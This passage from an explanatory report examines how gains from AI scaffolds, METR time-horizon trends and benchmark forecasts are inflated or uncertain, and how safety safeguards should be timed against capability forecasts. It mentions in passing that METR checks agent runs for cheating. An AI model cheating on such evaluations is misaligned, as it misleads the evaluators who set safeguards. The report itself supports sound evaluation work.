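For the invented claim, suppose that ten times as much training compute adds 20 points to the score. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^(gain / 20). The reported 6 points are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2.0, the corrected 3.7 points to multiplying it by 1.5, and the 1.7 points from design to multiplying it by 1.2.

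Because the gain is in the exponent, an error in a large gain can change the compute estimate several-fold. Davidson and colleagues estimated that LATS, one of the agents that Kapoor and colleagues later retested, improved HotpotQA performance as much as multiplying training compute by about 400. LATS scored 39 points higher than ReAct, while a model with about ten times the training compute gained only 15 points, so the estimate was 10^(39/15). If the true gain had been 29 points, the factor would have been about 86. Davidson and colleagues called their estimate very uncertain because they had only two data points for the relationship between compute and score.

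### What the compute estimates rest on

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' results and ran no experiments themselves. For each method they used one paper, often the one that introduced it. The inflation in those papers therefore carries over to their estimates.

Their procedure also introduced some selection. When several pairs of models on a benchmark gave different estimates, they usually kept the highest, and they reported the tasks they considered most representative. Two other choices lowered their estimates. They compared each method with the best available baseline when there were several, and many of their figures are lower bounds because a small model with the method outperformed a much larger model without it.

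They also warned that papers may use benchmarks on which a method does unusually well. A high factor can mean that the method works well, or that extra training compute barely improves scores on that benchmark. One of their formulas gave a factor of 1,200,000 for a combination of methods on a mathematics benchmark, and they considered estimates like this implausibly high.

The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on the choice of data. The main estimate was a factor of about 9 on some mathematics and common-sense tests, based on Google's PaLM models. But the largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and prompting more valuable. An appendix used results from other models that probably had a better balance of size and training data. The factor was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of the eight tests, with a median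 of 1.4. The eighth estimate was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. At nine months per doubling, a factor of 9 is equivalent to 29 months of progress and a factor of 1.4 to about four. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since most of the appendix's tests involved less mathematics.

The evidence on scaffolds is especially limited. The summary table lists three kinds but gives an estimate for only one, a factor of more than 10 for LATS on HumanEval. The baseline was a plain prompt with a few worked examples, and LATS used about 80 times as much compute to answer each problem. Simple retries did about as well on HumanEval at a small fraction of the cost, so this factor is a poor measure of the design's value. For many agent tasks the measure can't be used, because a model without tools can't attempt them, however much compute went into its training.

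A forecaster shouldn't multiply the factors for several methods either. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining methods, but had too little data to measure the effect. In a follow-up for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast these methods improve over time. Their estimates were very rough, and they concluded that existing data were insufficient and that researchers needed to run experiments.

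The 2023 study is still good evidence that inexpensive methods can substantially improve a finished model, but its factors are too uncertain to use directly in a forecast.

### Errors in level and errors in slope

How inflation affects a forecast depends on whether the inflation changes over time. If every score in a trend is 3 points too high, the trend line is too high by the same amount but has the right slope. If scores rise 1.5 points a month, every predicted date is then two months too early.

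If inflation grows over time, the measured trend will be too steep. This could happen if developers tuned their scaffolds to a benchmark more each year. Suppose true performance rises by 1.5 points a month and inflation adds another 0.3. The measured trend is then 1.8 points a month, and a target 30 points away seems 17 months away instead of 20. For a target 60 points away, the error doubles to nearly seven months. The trend will be too flat if inflation shrinks, for example because later testers use better baselines.

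The same applies to time horizons. If inflation grew from nothing to a factor of 1.5 over two years, a true doubling time of 131 days would appear to be 119 days. A constant factor of 1.5 would leave the doubling time unchanged but make every forecast date 77 days too early.

Two reanalyses of METR's data show both patterns. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR removed seven faulty tasks, which raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28%, so the comparison between the two models didn't change. In January 2026, METR made a larger change to its tasks, which affected models unevenly. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

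Most uncertainty about METR's human working times seems to affect the length of the time horizons rather than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 equals more than five months of growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which might change the doubling time.

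A trend can also bend because progress really has changed speed. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. One possible cause is that AI helps with AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this was happening at the company. Outsiders can't fully check its conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

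Faster progress also means that a scaffold gain of a given size equals fewer months of progress. If the invented benchmark's score rose by 3 points a month instead of 1.5, the reported 6-point gain would equal two months of progress instead of four.

### Gains that the trend already contains

The trend in past scores usually includes gains from better scaffolds, so adding a new scaffold's gain to it can count scaffold progress twice. Suppose the invented benchmark's best score has risen by 18 points a year, of which better models contributed 12 and better scaffolds 6. Extending the trend for another year already assumes 6 more points from scaffolds. A forecaster who adds the new scaffold's 6 points predicts a rise of 24, including 12 from scaffolds, without any evidence that scaffolds have started to improve faster.

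METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testers first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold, such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, and check for cheating and for attempts that had too few tokens. METR's time-horizon trend therefore already reflects a moderate amount of elicitation for each model, and a forecaster should add only what a scaffold contributes beyond that.

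A trend measured with one simple, unchanging scaffold doesn't include improvements in scaffolds. Adding a gain to it is reasonable if the gain was measured against a similar scaffold and the method that produced it will still help future models.

### A forecast with low and high elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation instead of adding a gain to a trend. They extended the trend in the best models' Chatbot Arena ratings, then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into benchmark scores. In tests on past data from 38 models, this method had a typical error of about 9.5 points.

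The low forecast used results from 17 models, all run in one simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. The high forecast added the best public results, most of which came from different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | Low forecast for January 2026 | High forecast for January 2026 |
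| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | None, for lack of data |

One forecast predicted that agents would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation, but not until January 2028 with low elicitation, a difference of nearly two years.

Pimpale and colleagues' high forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 87% in January 2026, was probably somewhat too high, although they had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. A reader's comment in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) put the best score at about 75% in August 2025, and Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used 80.8% as the strong starting score in their example of how weak settings add up. Both figures are well below 87%, but neither source is a full record of the leaderboard in January 2026.

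The low forecast was probably too low. In the 2026 KTH study, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in a minimal scaffold, more than 9 points above the forecast, and it was probably not the strongest model available. The two setups were not identical, however.

If both errors are real, the gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds was much smaller than the 33 points in the forecast. One likely reason is that newer models do more of the work that scaffolds did for earlier models. METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over its own scaffolds fits this explanation. Adding the 29-point gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to every later model's score would have made the forecasts too high, even if the original measurement was accurate.

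### The dispute over METR's intervals

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative, but said she didn't take the exact figure literally.

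That spring, critics said that such intervals were too wide to separate models with obviously different abilities, and that METR had too few long tasks. METR researchers agreed that they had too few long tasks. But they replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models in a similar way, so the differences between models are generally significant.

A paired comparison relies on the same reasoning. If the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated, but the ranking and the growth rate can still be about right. The reply doesn't, however, help a forecaster who wants to know when AI will manage tasks of a particular length, because that depends on how long the horizon actually is. At 131 days per doubling, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 16 months of progress, while a scaffold that multiplies the horizon by 1.2 equals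 about one month.

Adding long tasks narrows the interval. METR's January update increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But only 5 of the 31 tasks had a measured human time, and the times for the rest were estimated. Since May 2026, METR's website has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

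### How to enter a gain as a distribution

A single corrected number leaves out the uncertainty that remains after shrinkage. The estimated contribution of the invented scaffold's design is 1.7 points, with a 95% range of about −2 to 5 points, or a standard deviation of about 1.9. The speed of progress is also uncertain, so suppose it averages 1.5 points a month with a standard deviation of 0.3.

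To predict when the score will rise by 30 points, from 40% to 70%, a computer draws a gain and a speed at random from these distributions and calculates

months needed = (30 − gain) / speed.

It repeats this thousands of times. The median result is 19 months, and 80% of the results fall between about 15 and 26 months. Without the scaffold, the median would be 20 months, and with the reported gain of 6 points it would be 16.

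Almost all the spread comes from uncertainty about the speed of progress. If the gain were known to be exactly 1.7 points, the 80% range would still be about 15 to 25 months. So once a forecaster has corrected the gain, better information about the speed of progress is more useful than another test of the scaffold. This is less true for nearby targets, because errors in the estimated speed have less time to add up.

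The distribution should also allow for the possibility that newer models won't need the scaffold. If the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of this happening before the target date, half the draws should use a gain of zero. The average contribution then falls to 0.85 points, equivalent to a little over half a month.

Distributions that reflect the full uncertainty can be very wide. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that agents would match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

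### The cost of each error in a safety decision

A company that overestimates a scaffold's gain may buy a product that isn't worth its price, and one that underestimates it may miss a useful tool. These mistakes often cost similar amounts, so the company can plan around the middle of the distribution. For a government or developer preparing safeguards, the two mistakes are usually not equally bad. Overestimating future ability means paying for safeguards before they are needed, while underestimating it means a dangerous system may arrive before the safeguards are ready.

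When costs grow steadily with each month of error, the best deadline for the safeguards is the date by which the chance that the dangerous ability has already arrived equals

cost of a month early / (cost of a month early + cost of a month late).

If finishing the safeguards a month late is nine times as bad as finishing them a month early, the company should accept a 10% chance that the capability arrives first. In the example, the safeguards should then be ready in about 15 months, although the median forecast is 19. If late and early are equally bad, the acceptable chance is 50% and the right date is the median.

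Predicting a capability too late does more harm than predicting it too early, which is a reason to plan for the early end of the forecast distribution but not to leave the gain uncorrected. An inflated gain adds a safety margin of unknown size, which may be large for a badly tested scaffold and zero for a well-tested one. It is better to correct the gain first and then choose a safety margin explicitly.

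Davidson and colleagues recommend such a margin, which they call a safety buffer. They advise testing models with the best methods available, treating the result as a lower bound, and introducing protections before a model reaches a level considered dangerous. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded on just 10% of attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks.

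METR used the upper end of a distribution of projections in its late 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It resampled its data many times to get a range of values for the model's time horizon and for how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models were growing. It also started each projection from an earlier date, because a developer may have a model for some time before releasing it. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR considered this too low to pose either of the two catastrophic risks it was studying, but warned that a break in the trend could make the projection wrong.

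METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came in February, two months before that date. The projection was for OpenAI's models, and the interval for Opus 4.6 is too wide to show whether it was above or below the worst case. Even so, another company had come close to a level that, under METR's method, OpenAI had only a small chance of exceeding. Correcting a scaffold multiplier from 1.5 to 1.2 would have lowered the worst case by a fifth, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate, whose interval spans a factor of 12.
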